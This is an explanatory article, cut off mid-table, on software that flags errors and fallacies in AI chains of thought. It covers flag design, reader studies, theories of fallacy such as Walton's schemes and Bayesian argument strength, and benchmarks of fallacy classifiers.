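# Automated Fallacy and Error Flags on Machine-Generated Reasoning

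## What are error flags on machine reasoning, and why attach them?

An error flag is a mark that software attaches to a passage of text to warn that it may contain an error, much as spelling checkers have done for decades. AI researchers are concerned with flags on the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps that a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) writes before or alongside its answer. A reader can in principle check the answer by checking these steps, but they are often long and fluent, so a flag shows the reader where to look first. Fact-checkers put warnings on false news stories before anyone put them on machine reasoning, and much of the evidence on how readers respond to warnings comes from news headlines.

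An invented case shows the main varieties. A town council asks an AI assistant whether the public library should open on Sundays. The assistant recommends Sunday opening and gives ten sentences of reasoning.

> (1) The library closes on Sundays and employs two librarians. (2) The next town began opening its library on Sundays last January, and its loans rose by 8 per cent over the year. (3) Sunday opening therefore caused the rise. (4) Dr Hale, who has studied library opening hours for twenty years, finds that Sunday visitors are mostly families, so ours probably would be too. (5) Parliament first allowed English towns to fund public libraries in 1950. (6) Six hours on each of 50 Sundays comes to 300 hours a year. (7) At £40 an hour for staff, that comes to £1,200. (8) The library's three librarians could share the shifts. (9) Many people are free on Sundays. (10) The council could run a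 six-month trial first.

A checking program goes over the text and attaches three flags.

| Passage | Verdict | Reason | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3) | Unsupported step | Something else may have raised the loans | Sentence (2) gives only the timing | 0.8 |
| (4) | Fallacy: appeal to authority | The claim rests on one person's word | None | 0.6 |
| (5) | False statement | The date is a century late | Public Libraries Act 1850 | 0.9 |

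An unsupported step does not follow from the premises and evidence given before it. It may still be true, and Sunday opening may well have brought in the extra loans. A fact-check warning concerns whether a statement is true, whatever its role in the argument, so the program has to consult something outside the text. A fallacy is an argument that fails a test arguments of its kind must pass, and so is weaker than it looks. For an argument from expert opinion, one such test is whether the person is an expert in the field. Dr Hale is, so the flag on (4) is a mistake. The program also missed that the staff cost in (7) should be £12,000 and that the three librarians in (8) contradict the two in (1).

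### The parts of a flag and who issues it

The table has a column for each of the five parts of a full flag: the passage marked, the verdict, the reason, the evidence and the confidence. Real flags often leave some out. A bare underline marks a passage and hints at a verdict, but the reader has to guess the reason. Readers can look up the 1850 Act, but they can't look up a confidence of 0.6, which might mean the chance that the passage is wrong or the chance that the software read it correctly. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that people interpret AI confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways.

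An error flag may come from the model that wrote the reasoning, on a second pass. It may also come from a different model, which has the advantage of not having made the mistake, or from a person, such as a fact-checker or an editor. Formal checkers, which are programs that use logic to test statements against explicit rules, may also issue flags.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a formal checker, and *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the parts of its flags in detail. A company uploads a document of rules, such as a staff handbook, and the software translates the rules into formal logic. When a chatbot later answers a question, several language models translate the question and the answer into the same logic. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then compares the answer with the rules.

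Suppose the handbook grants parental leave to full-time staff after more than 12 months, and a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether she qualifies. The solver marks the answer "yes" as valid and returns the rule that proves it. It would mark an answer that broke a rule as invalid and return the broken rule. If the employee had not mentioned her length of service, the solver would report that "yes" is possible but unproven, which is nearly the definition of an unsupported step. It would also return one scenario in which the answer holds and another in which it fails.

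The confidence score in this system is the share of the translating models that agreed on what the text meant. Even at a score of 1.0, the models may all have misread the text in the same way. The solver's logic is sound, so when a verdict is wrong, the translation is usually at fault. The verdict also covers only what the models managed to translate. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The claim may pass as valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine. An unflagged passage may therefore have been tested and found sound, or never tested at all, and readers may not notice the difference. The implied-truth effect is a rise in belief in unflagged content when other content carries flags.

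### Error flags and "written by AI" labels

Lawmakers have shown more interest in a different mark, the label that tells readers a machine wrote the text. That label applies to the whole text, so it doesn't show readers which sentences to check. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

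Such labels do have some effect on readers. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A note that ChatGPT had generated it lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change support for the policy. Both experiments used short persuasive or news texts, so they are only indirect evidence about a reader working through a chain of reasoning. Still, a label that looks the same on good and bad arguments seems unlikely to help readers tell them apart.

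### Four measures of a set of flags

Four of the ten sentences in the library argument contain an error: (3), (5), (7) and (8). The base rate is the share of all passages that contain an error, here four in ten. Recall is the share of real errors that get flagged. The program caught (3) and (5) but missed (7) and (8), so its recall is two in four. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, here two in three. The false-positive rate is the share of sound passages that get flagged, here one in six, because the program flagged Dr Hale's sentence.

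People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, because a mistaken flag lowers the first and raises the second. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, while the false-positive rate is the share of sound sentences that are flagged. If one of three flags is mistaken and the text has six sound sentences, precision is two-thirds and the false-positive rate is one-sixth. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be lower on a text of the same length with fewer errors, because the program would have fewer errors to catch and more sound sentences to flag by mistake.

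All four numbers also depend on the unit being flagged. If the program had marked the whole argument as "contains an error", the flag would have been correct but not much use to the council.

### What readers miss unaided

The case for attaching flags is that readers miss errors without them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this on machine reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?*. They took 400 social situations, each an image with a short description, and had GPT-4V write a chain of thought leading to a verdict that the conduct was morally acceptable or unacceptable. After two annotators had checked that the chains were free of errors, the researchers introduced errors into some of them. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed the transition. For a contradiction, they rewrote such a sentence to negate its main claim. For a hallucination, they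 inserted a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

Each of 800 American crowd workers then saw one situation with one unflagged chain of reasoning and one verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
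|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Three in five readers failed to notice a missing step, and about one in three missed a contradiction or an invented detail. The first row gives the readers' false-positive rate, which suggests that the other rows slightly overstate how well readers detected errors. Participants answered yes or no and did not have to point to the error, so some who said yes to a damaged chain may have objected to something else in it.

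People who agreed with the verdict tended to miss the error. Reporting an error had a correlation of −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust (−1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). On damaged chains, people who missed the error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, similar to readers of clean chains. Those who reported an error rated their agreement at 3.30 and their trust at 1.99.

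Park and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove agreeing makes people read carelessly, since they recorded who noticed an error and could not assign it. But they did vary the verdict, giving each situation one version whose verdict matched the label in the source benchmark and one whose verdict went against it. When the verdict matched the label, 4% of readers reported an error in clean reasoning, 31% in reasoning with an omission and 55% in reasoning with a contradiction. When it didn't match, the figures were 27%, 48% and 82%. The gap between clean and damaged reasoning was about the same in both versions, so an unwelcome verdict seems to have made people readier to report errors, even where there were none, without making them much better at telling damaged reasoning from clean. On a moral question that is not plainly a fault, since someone who thinks the conclusion is wrong has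 some reason to suspect the steps, but it is a poor way to find a bad step toward a conclusion one likes.

The researchers also reworded the chains with hedges ("might", "perhaps"), neutral markers, or boosters ("definitely", "without doubt"). Among readers of the confident wording, 40.5% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the neutral wording and 50.4% for the hedged wording. These shares appear to pool clean chains with damaged ones, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording did lead readers to miss real errors. Agreement and trust did not change.

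It is unclear how far these results apply to the reasoning people meet in daily use. The errors were planted one at a time, whereas real chains mix them. Moral questions about pictures have no answer key, and a wrong sum may be easier to catch. The omission figure needs particular care because everyday arguments often leave premises unsaid, and a reader may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. On the other hand, the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error, which is more prompting than a chatbot user normally gets. Park and colleagues regard the question as a fair proxy for ordinary skimming, but it seems more likely to have made people look harder than usual.

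Some support comes from outside moral reasoning. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which people put more trust in a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Verification tools made users more sceptical. The study concerned false information, not faulty inference, so it bears mainly on fact-check warnings.

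Flags help only if the software catches errors that readers miss, and it is doubtful that it does so for omissions. Park and colleagues gave the same chains to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have since been replaced by newer versions. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations, but only 30–68% of omissions. In a repeat with five separate attempts per chain, the checker caught every contradiction every time but missed more than half of the omissions on all five attempts. Omissions are probably harder for both people and models to catch because they have to notice that a step is missing, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Omissions were also the most common error in chains that the six models wrote themselves, as judged by GPT-5.2.

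The wording of the instruction strongly affected the checking model's results. The model found 31% of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error and 79% when given a list of the error types, and it flagged 20% of the clean chains in both cases. When told to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90% of omissions but also flagged half of the clean chains.

### Marks in products in late 2026

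Few assistants on sale show readers anything like the library example. The nearest is probably LeapSpace, a research assistant from the scientific publisher Elsevier. Elsevier's *Research with confidence* (2026) describes a shield beside each claim in an answer. Clicking the shield searches Scopus, the publisher's database of academic literature, for up to 40 relevant sources, and a panel then shows how many support the claim, contradict it or give mixed evidence. *Claim Radar for Corporate R&D* describes the same feature, called Claim Radar, for company scientists. Because the shield appears beside every claim and the evidence counts appear only after a click, the shield does not direct readers to the weak claims.

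Amazon's formal checker, which is generally available but only in English, sends its flags to the developer who builds the chatbot. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks return findings and do not block text. The developer decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information, so the user may never learn about the flag.

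Microsoft uses a different kind of check in Copilot's Researcher tool, where an option called Critique has one of OpenAI's GPT models draft a report and Anthropic's Claude review and improve it before the user sees it. Microsoft restricts the option to an early-access programme, and its help page mentions no marks on the finished text. Google once came closer to a true flag with a double-check button in Gemini. According to an older Google help page, the button highlighted a statement in green when a web search found similar content and in orange when it found content that was likely different. The current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes a button that lists sources and does not mention the highlights.

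Judging by these pages, the flags on the market mostly show whether a claim agrees with an outside source or rule. None of the four companies describes a flag that names a fallacy.

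## What makes an argument fallacious?

A flag that names a fallacy is a claim about how well the reasons for a conclusion support it. The flag on the sentence about Dr Hale meant that an expert's word gave the council less reason to expect families on Sundays than it seemed to. The wording alone could not show whether the flag was right. If a firm selling library software had paid for Dr Hale's research, the sentence would read the same, but the argument would be weaker.

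### The textbook list

Logic textbooks have usually taught fallacies as a list of bad forms of argument. In his *Introduction to Logic* (1961), the philosopher Irving Copi explained eighteen informal fallacies, which logicians discuss without formal symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives typical examples. Someone who credits a fall in unemployment to a tax cut merely because the tax cut came first commits *post hoc ergo propter hoc* (after this, therefore because of this). Someone who rejects a woman's plan for the wetlands because the police once arrested her for hunting without a licence commits an *ad hominem*, an attack on the person. Relying on someone with no relevant expertise is a fallacious appeal to authority.

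In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin called the usual textbook chapter on fallacies "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined" and complained that it had almost no connection with modern logic. He said nearly all the textbooks defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true.

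That definition is too broad, because few good everyday arguments are valid in this sense. For example, a doctor's diagnosis can be wrong even when every symptom fits. The definition also excludes begging the question, one of the oldest fallacies. Someone might argue that every member of a committee went to Eton, that Fortescue is a member, and that Fortescue therefore went to Eton. The argument is valid, but it proves nothing if the speaker could only know the first premise by already knowing where Fortescue went to school. The same argument is good if the speaker knows the first premise from a bylaw that admits only people who went to Eton.

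*The Coherence of Hamblin's Fallacies* (Johnson, 2011) credits Hamblin with reviving the study of fallacies. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Hitchcock found little improvement when he examined six of the most widely used textbooks in 2023. Fallacy-detection software takes many of its labels from the same textbook list.

### Schemes and critical questions

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, starts from patterns of inference that are normally reasonable. He calls them argumentation schemes. The scheme for expert opinion runs as follows:

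1. E is an expert.
2. E asserts that A is true.
3. If an expert asserts that something is true, then it is true.
4. So A is true.

Experts are often wrong, so the conclusion in line 3 stands only until someone gives a reason to withdraw it. Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions, which are checks that an argument of that kind must pass. The scheme for expert opinion has six. The table applies them to two people who both say that human emissions are warming the planet. The example is adapted from *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026).

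| Critical question | Climatologist | Talk-show host | Who must produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source a credible expert? | Yes | No | The person arguing |
| Is the claim in the source's field? | Yes | No | The person arguing |
| Did the source say something that implies the claim? | Yes | Yes | The person arguing |
| Does the assertion rest on evidence? | Yes, climate research | None offered | The person arguing |
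| Is the source trustworthy? | No known reason for doubt | No known reason for doubt | The challenger |
| Do other experts agree? | Yes | Yes | The challenger |

The last column follows Walton's division of the burden of proof. If a challenger just asks whether the source is an expert, that suspends the argument until the arguer answers. Asking whether the source is biased has no effect until the challenger offers some evidence. A flagging program that followed this division could fairly flag an argument for not stating the source's credentials, but it would need outside evidence to flag one for bias.

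The argument from the talk-show host is a fallacy because it fails the question about expertise. On this account, a complete fallacy flag would name the scheme, the question that the argument fails, and the fact that makes it fail. "Appeal to authority" names only the scheme, and the climatologist's argument uses that scheme too. The mistaken flag on Dr Hale also named only the scheme. This error is common, since Singh and colleagues found that classifiers recognise schemes rather than fallacies.

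Walton explains that people fall for such arguments because they take a mental shortcut. "An expert says so, therefore it is so" is quick and usually works, but it skips line 3 and everything that could defeat the argument. A person can also misuse a good expert by shutting off questions, for instance by answering every doubt with "You're not a doctor, are you?" This treats a default rule as though it had no exceptions, so even an argument that cites a real climatologist can become fallacious if the arguer blocks questions about it.

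The difference between a fallacy and a false premise can depend on whether the arguer states a false claim or only assumes it. If the arguer says that the talk-show host is a climate scientist, the premise is false, and Walton is reluctant to call that a fallacy. Walton is readier to do so if the arguer relies on the host's expertise without stating it. A program might therefore need a fact-check warning for the first version and a fallacy flag for the second, though both mislead the reader in the same way.

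*Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) objects to the scheme account on the grounds that people often arguing in a certain pattern does not show that the pattern justifies its conclusions. Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, add that the list of questions may be incomplete. Someone who has heard good answers to all six may still wonder whether there is a relevant seventh, and the scheme doesn't specify whether that person must now accept the claim. It also gives no measure of how much an argument weakens when it passes five questions and fails one.

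### The same form, strong or weak

The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, supply such a measure from probability theory. They treat a reason as evidence and ask how far it should move a person's belief in the conclusion. Write h for the claim and e for the source's assertion of it. Bayes' theorem then gives the belief a person should hold after hearing the source:

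> P(h given e) = P(h) × P(e if h is true) ÷ [P(h) × P(e if h is true) + P(not h) × P(e if h is false)]

Suppose a listener is undecided about a claim and gives it a probability of 0.5. If a source asserts the claim with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, Bayes' rule raises the listener's belief to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If another source asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true, belief stays at 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. Both arguments have the form "this person says so, so it is true", but only the first gives the listener a reason to change their belief.

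How much a claim should change a listener's belief depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 3 to 1 for the informative source and 1 to 1 for the empty one. A source who makes the claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true is just as uninformative as the coin-tosser. Critical questions are useful because their answers can change these probabilities. If the informative source were paid by someone who profits from the claim, a listener might raise the chance of hearing it when false from 0.3 to 0.8, and belief would then rise only to about 0.53. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) builds Walton's questions about experts into a network of such probabilities, and Hahn and Hornikx argue that each approach is incomplete without the other. The schemes supply the questions, and the probabilities are used to work out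 how much each answer should change belief.

The same is true of other fallacies on the textbook list. "No side effects appeared in the trials, so the drug is safe" is an argument from ignorance, because it infers safety from a lack of evidence of harm. Suppose the drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and the trials would detect 90% of toxic drugs and give a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. A clean result then raises belief in safety from 0.5 to 0.9. If the trials caught only 10% of toxic drugs, the same result would leave belief at 0.5. Hahn and Oaksford compare such arguments with "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", which is very weak because nobody has a good test for ghosts and belief in them starts low.

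They extend the treatment to slippery slope arguments, whose strength depends on how bad the predicted outcome is as well as how likely it is. "Legalising cannabis would increase heroin use" is a better argument against legalisation than "legalising cannabis would increase listening to reggae", even if the two outcomes are equally likely.

The Bayesian account explains why an argument's form rarely determines whether it is fallacious, but it is harder to turn into a flag. Nobody has figures like 0.9 and 0.3 for Dr Hale. Argument strength also comes in degrees, while a flag is either there or not, so developers have to choose a cut-off that the theory does not provide. Even so, according to Hahn and Hornikx, experiments have often found that lay people's judgments of argument strength match the Bayesian prescriptions surprisingly well. Those experiments predate the chains of thought that language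 models now write, and judging one argument at a time is easier than judging forty in a row.

### The Fallacy Fork

If nearly every fallacy has a reasonable counterpart, the term "fallacy" may not be worth keeping. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue for this conclusion in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, using a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. Under a strict definition, a fallacy is an argument whose premises are supposed to prove the conclusion or at least strongly support it. Such arguments are plainly bad, but people rarely make them outside textbooks. Under a loose definition, a fallacy is an argument whose premises make the conclusion more plausible. These arguments are common, but many of them are reasonable.

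They use *post hoc* reasoning as an example. Someone takes a homeopathic pill for a cold, feels better three days later and credits the pill. Someone else eats a wild mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. The two arguments have the same form, but the mushroom argument is better because of facts that are not part of the form. Mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea, whereas colds clear up by themselves and a homeopathic pill has no plausible way of curing them. The mushroom argument becomes weaker if the person is on a plane and prone to airsickness, which is also not part of the form.

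Whether an attack on the person is fallacious also depends on the case. A court may reasonably hear that a witness shares an interest with the defendant, and readers may reasonably be wary of medical researchers on a drug company's payroll. Fallacy labels that ignore such differences are easy to abuse. Boudry and colleagues note that climate change deniers allege a *post hoc* fallacy when scientists attribute warming to carbon emissions.

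The library argument could fall on either side of the fork, depending on its wording. Its third sentence says that Sunday opening "therefore caused" the rise in loans, which is a strict *post hoc* argument. If the assistant had written that Sunday opening "probably helped", the argument would have been reasonable, since a library that opens on more days has an obvious way to lend more books. Its strength would then depend on whether loans were already rising in the next town, and on what happened in towns that kept their libraries shut on Sundays.

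One objection is that the fork is a false dilemma, since Walton's critical questions offer a middle way between the strict and the loose definition. Boudry and colleagues anticipate this. They remark that Walton's conclusion, that *post hoc* reasoners err by leaping too quickly, "leaves almost all the work to be done", because someone still has to weigh the mechanism and the background facts. This seems right about labels such as "*post hoc*", but it has less force against a flag that specifies which critical question an argument fails. Checking whether a named person is a climatologist, for example, takes much less work than judging the whole case for climate change.

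Other critics dispute the claim that clear cases are rare. A reply from the New England Skeptical Society (The NESS, 2017) accepts that the fork exists but denies that it makes fallacies useless in everyday critical thinking. Boudry answered that his critics claimed fallacies were abundant but offered hardly any real ones. One of them had listed the link between asbestos and cancer as an example of *post hoc* reasoning, although that link is real. In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, he recalls asking students to find fallacies, and most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies. He found almost none when he tried the exercise himself, and he suspects that people who have to find fallacies lower their standards until they do. The checking model that Park and colleagues told to look for missing steps made a similar mistake, flagging half of the clean chains.

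The disagreement is about the factual question of how many bad arguments are clearly bad. A category can be useful without a sharp boundary. Boudry and colleagues keep the word "pseudoscience", which has no sharp definition, because astrology and homeopathy are such clear examples of it. Their evidence that fallacies lack clear examples comes from human debates about religion, medicine and the paranormal, so it doesn't show how often a language model bluntly writes "therefore caused" without adequate support. They also suggest something close to a flag. When people suspect an *ad hominem*, they can ask what would make the person's character relevant to the issue, without using the word "fallacy", which Boudry and colleagues think mostly serves to end discussions.

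### What a correct flag leaves open

A fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. A program would be right to flag the argument that human emissions are warming the planet because a talk-show host says so, but the conclusion is still true, and climatologists have good reasons for believing it. Concluding that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly is also a mistake, which sceptics call the fallacy fallacy.

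The reader may infer that this argument adds no support, or less than it seemed to, and should go back to the level of belief that the other evidence supports. A reader who moved from 0.5 to 0.75 on the word of a source, and then learns that the source says such things half the time whether or not they are true, should return to 0.5. Dropping to 0.25 would treat the bad argument as evidence against the claim. A reader who began at 0.9 on other grounds should stay there. A correct fact-check warning lets the reader infer much more. Once the council knows that the date in the fifth sentence of the library argument is wrong, it can discard the sentence.

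A bad argument sometimes counts a little against its conclusion. If an assistant has searched the climate literature and can cite only a talk-show host, a reader might suspect that it found nothing better. This is an argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Walton gives the example of someone who searches an expert system on coffee-producing countries, fails to find Guyana, and concludes that Guyana is not a major producer. The conclusion is reasonable if the system covers all the major producers. A reader who sees only the assistant's finished text seldom knows how thoroughly it searched.

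In a chain of thought, the reader also has to see which later steps depend on the flagged one. Without the claim that Sunday opening caused the rise in loans, the council loses its best evidence that its own loans would rise. The council still knows that many people are free on Sundays. The suggested six-month trial becomes more attractive, since it would help test whether Sunday opening increases loans.

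### Invalid steps in a proof

In mathematics, an argument's form can be enough to make it fallacious. Every number divisible by 4 is even, but a proof can't infer from this that an even number n is divisible by 4, since 6 is even and not divisible by 4. No further facts could excuse the step, because the conclusion of a proof must follow from its premises. Outside mathematics, the same form can be reasonable. Measles causes a rash, so a doctor who sees a child with a rash can reasonably suspect measles, knowing that the rash is some evidence but not proof. Hahn and Oaksford point to earlier research in which many apparent errors of logic turn out to be acceptable when judged as reasoning about probabilities.

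Adding premises to a proof also cannot undo a step that already follows, whereas new information can weaken an everyday argument. For example, a strong argument from expert opinion can become weak when a newspaper reveals who paid for the research.

Even in logic, though, a list of invalid forms is not enough to identify bad arguments, because valid arguments fit invalid forms too, as the philosopher Gerald Massey pointed out in 1981. "If it rains, the match is off; it is raining; so the match is off" is valid, but it also fits the invalid pattern "p, q, therefore r". Software that checks formal proofs therefore uses a list of permitted rules and rejects any step that none of them allows. Everyday reasoning has no such list, since even Walton's schemes permit a conclusion only until someone raises a good objection. A rejected step may still have a true conclusion. For example, a proof checker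 would reject the step from "8 is even" to "8 is divisible by 4", even though 8 is divisible by 4.

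## How reliable are current fallacy classifiers?

A fallacy classifier relies on labelled examples or written instructions that describe bad arguments, because it has no list of permitted rules as a proof checker does. Current classifiers are fairly good at naming the fallacy in a passage known to contain one, but much less reliable at deciding whether a passage contains one, and an error flag depends on that decision.

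### How developers build them

The classifiers that need the least computing power are encoders, small language models that read text but do not write it. Developers fine-tune an encoder by training it further on thousands of passages labelled by people, until it can predict the labels of new passages. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa on a collection of news comments. It reached an F1 score of 86.2% on unseen comments from the same collection. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

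Other developers ask a large language model to identify the fallacy. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) asked six models to choose which of 13 fallacies an argument contained. OpenAI's o4-mini chose correctly 61.7% of the time. The researchers then had o4-mini extract recurring patterns from labelled examples, such as citing a personal trait as proof of authority on an unrelated subject. Accuracy rose to 74.2% when the prompt included those patterns, along with similar worked examples and explanations.

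A stepwise classifier asks many small questions instead of one. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) broke the definitions of 232 fallacies into yes-or-no questions. They told the model to work through the questions and return a fallacy whose questions all had the answers its definition required.

### What the tests contain

| Test | Texts | Fallacy types | Sound passages |
|---|---|---|---|
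| LOGIC | 2,449 short examples from educational websites | 13 | None |
| MAFALDA | Passages that experts labelled | 23 | Yes |
| CoCoLoFa | 7,706 news comments that crowd workers wrote with AI help | 8 | Yes |
| Touché 2026 | Reddit comments | 8 | Yes, chosen because they resemble fallacies |

The 74.2% comes from LOGIC, where every passage contains a fallacy and the model only has to name it. This means LOGIC can't measure how often a model flags sound reasoning by mistake. A model that flagged every passage it read could still get a perfect score by naming LOGIC's fallacies correctly.

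Papadopulos and colleagues also tested o4-mini on two collections of real discussion. It reached 84.7% accuracy on Reddit comments, with "no fallacy" among the possible answers, and 81.7% on televised American presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "emotional language" would score 62.5%. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (2025) describes a competition that also used presidential debates, with audio as well as text.

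Sound passages make a test more informative only if they are hard to tell from fallacies. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which research teams submitted systems to separate fallacious comments from sound ones. The organisers picked each sound comment because its reasoning resembles a particular fallacy, so the test includes both legitimate and illegitimate appeals to experts. The figures below come from the official results, which rank the systems by F1 averaged over the two classes (Touché, 2026). Each false-positive rate is one minus the system's published recall on sound comments.

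| System, using the original comments | Fallacies caught | Sound comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 78.3% | 16.9% |
| Second-highest F1 | 63.5% | 12.7% |
| Most fallacies caught | 92.2% | 55.1% |
| Organisers' own language-model baseline | 77.4% | 77.1% |

The baseline flagged sound and fallacious comments at the same rate, so its flags did not help tell them apart. The best system did far better but still missed more than one fallacy in five and flagged about one sound comment in six.

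The same results include much higher scores on a second version of each comment, which the organisers supplied after it had been rewritten by someone or something that knew the correct label. In their worked example, a driver complains about two unreliable Hondas and calls the brand overrated, while in the rewrite the driver declares that every Honda ever made is the same. The best F1 on the rewrites was 0.957, against 0.807 on the originals. Even a simple statistical method that only weighs which words occur scored 0.875 on the rewrites, better than any system on the originals, so the wording of the rewrites apparently gave away the label. The higher scores are misleading because someone checking a new piece of reasoning would not have a rewrite like this.

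### How often people agree

These scores all measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about fallacies. Researchers usually measure agreement between labelers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025) cite a kappa of only 0.38 for hasty generalisation in the Reddit collection from which Touché takes its data.

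Blodgett and colleagues built their own collection, CAMPFIRE, to do better. Three annotators with training in linguistics labeled articles on Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and a train derailment in Ohio clause by clause, using 25 labels with explicit tests for each. For a slippery slope, the text must present a starting event and a more extreme resulting event, both intentional, and treat the first as an indirect cause of the second. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 on whether a clause contained a fallacy. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 on which fallacy it was, excluding clauses that both annotators had marked as containing none.

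The annotators' agreement is high for this kind of work, partly because they avoided judgements that need outside knowledge. For instance, they dropped the ordinary straw man label because an annotator would have to know what the opponent really thinks. But whether an argument is fallacious often depends on such knowledge. A slippery slope argument with excellent evidence for every stage would still seem to meet all the criteria for the label. The annotators may therefore have agreed more on which pattern a clause follows than on whether the reasoning is bad.

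Language models did much worse than the annotators on CAMPFIRE. The three articles in the evaluation contained 14 fallacies, of which OpenAI's o1 labelled 3 correctly and GPT-4o labelled 1. The sample is small, both models date from 2024, and the annotators had an advantage because they wrote the answer key together. When o1 flagged clauses that contained no fallacy, it often seems to have reacted to a single feature, such as the word "blame" or an insult like "charlatan", even though the other elements of the fallacy were missing.

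Some disagreements over labels have no obvious right answer. Singh had two people label 60 online arguments as valid or fallacious, and they agreed on 88.3%. They disagreed on "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist", which one annotator considered a false dichotomy because it left out agnostics and the other read as a definition. LOGIC has a similar case in which a doctor defends a drug because the department has used it for years with good results. The official label is irrelevant authority, but o4-mini labeled it an appeal to popularity. A reader might equally call it an appeal to tradition or a reasonable reliance on clinical experience.

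### Sound arguments that use a fallacy's scheme

Vague labels would matter less if classifiers at least did not flag clearly sound arguments, but Singh and colleagues suspected that existing benchmarks could not test this. Two annotators searched 183 passages from the valid classes of four benchmarks for sound arguments that use the same argumentation scheme as one of the fallacies, and found three. About half of MAFALDA's supposedly valid passages were questions, fragments and stray remarks rather than arguments. Nearly all of CoCoLoFa's were arguments, but they followed patterns that resemble none of its eight fallacies.

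A classifier can do well on such material without judging any reasoning. It only has to detect that a passage cites an authority or generalises from a few cases, because almost every such passage in the benchmark is a fallacy. To supply the missing sound arguments, Singh and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write two from scratch for each fallacious comment, on the same topic and at about the same length.

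| Role | Comment | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Source fallacy | My dentist says Sunday opening would double library visits, so it will. | Expert opinion |
| Matched argument | The county's visitor-survey chief says Sunday opening would double library visits, so it probably will. | Expert opinion |
| Control argument | Visits doubled in 40 of the 50 towns that tried Sunday opening, so ours might too. | Generalisation from a sample |

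The matched argument uses the source's scheme but answers the critical question that the source fails. The control argument uses the scheme of one of the other seven fallacies. A different model, from DeepSeek, discarded matched arguments that departed from their scheme or changed the conclusion, and control arguments that kept the source's scheme. That left 655 matched and 738 control arguments from CoCoLoFa.

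The researchers' main classifier was ModernBERT, an encoder they had fine-tuned on CoCoLoFa. It flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own valid comments and 58.9% of the matched arguments. They also tested three language models, which had to choose one fallacy from a list of eight or answer "none".

| Classifier | Benchmark's own valid comments flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Given the source fallacy's name: matched minus control |
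|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
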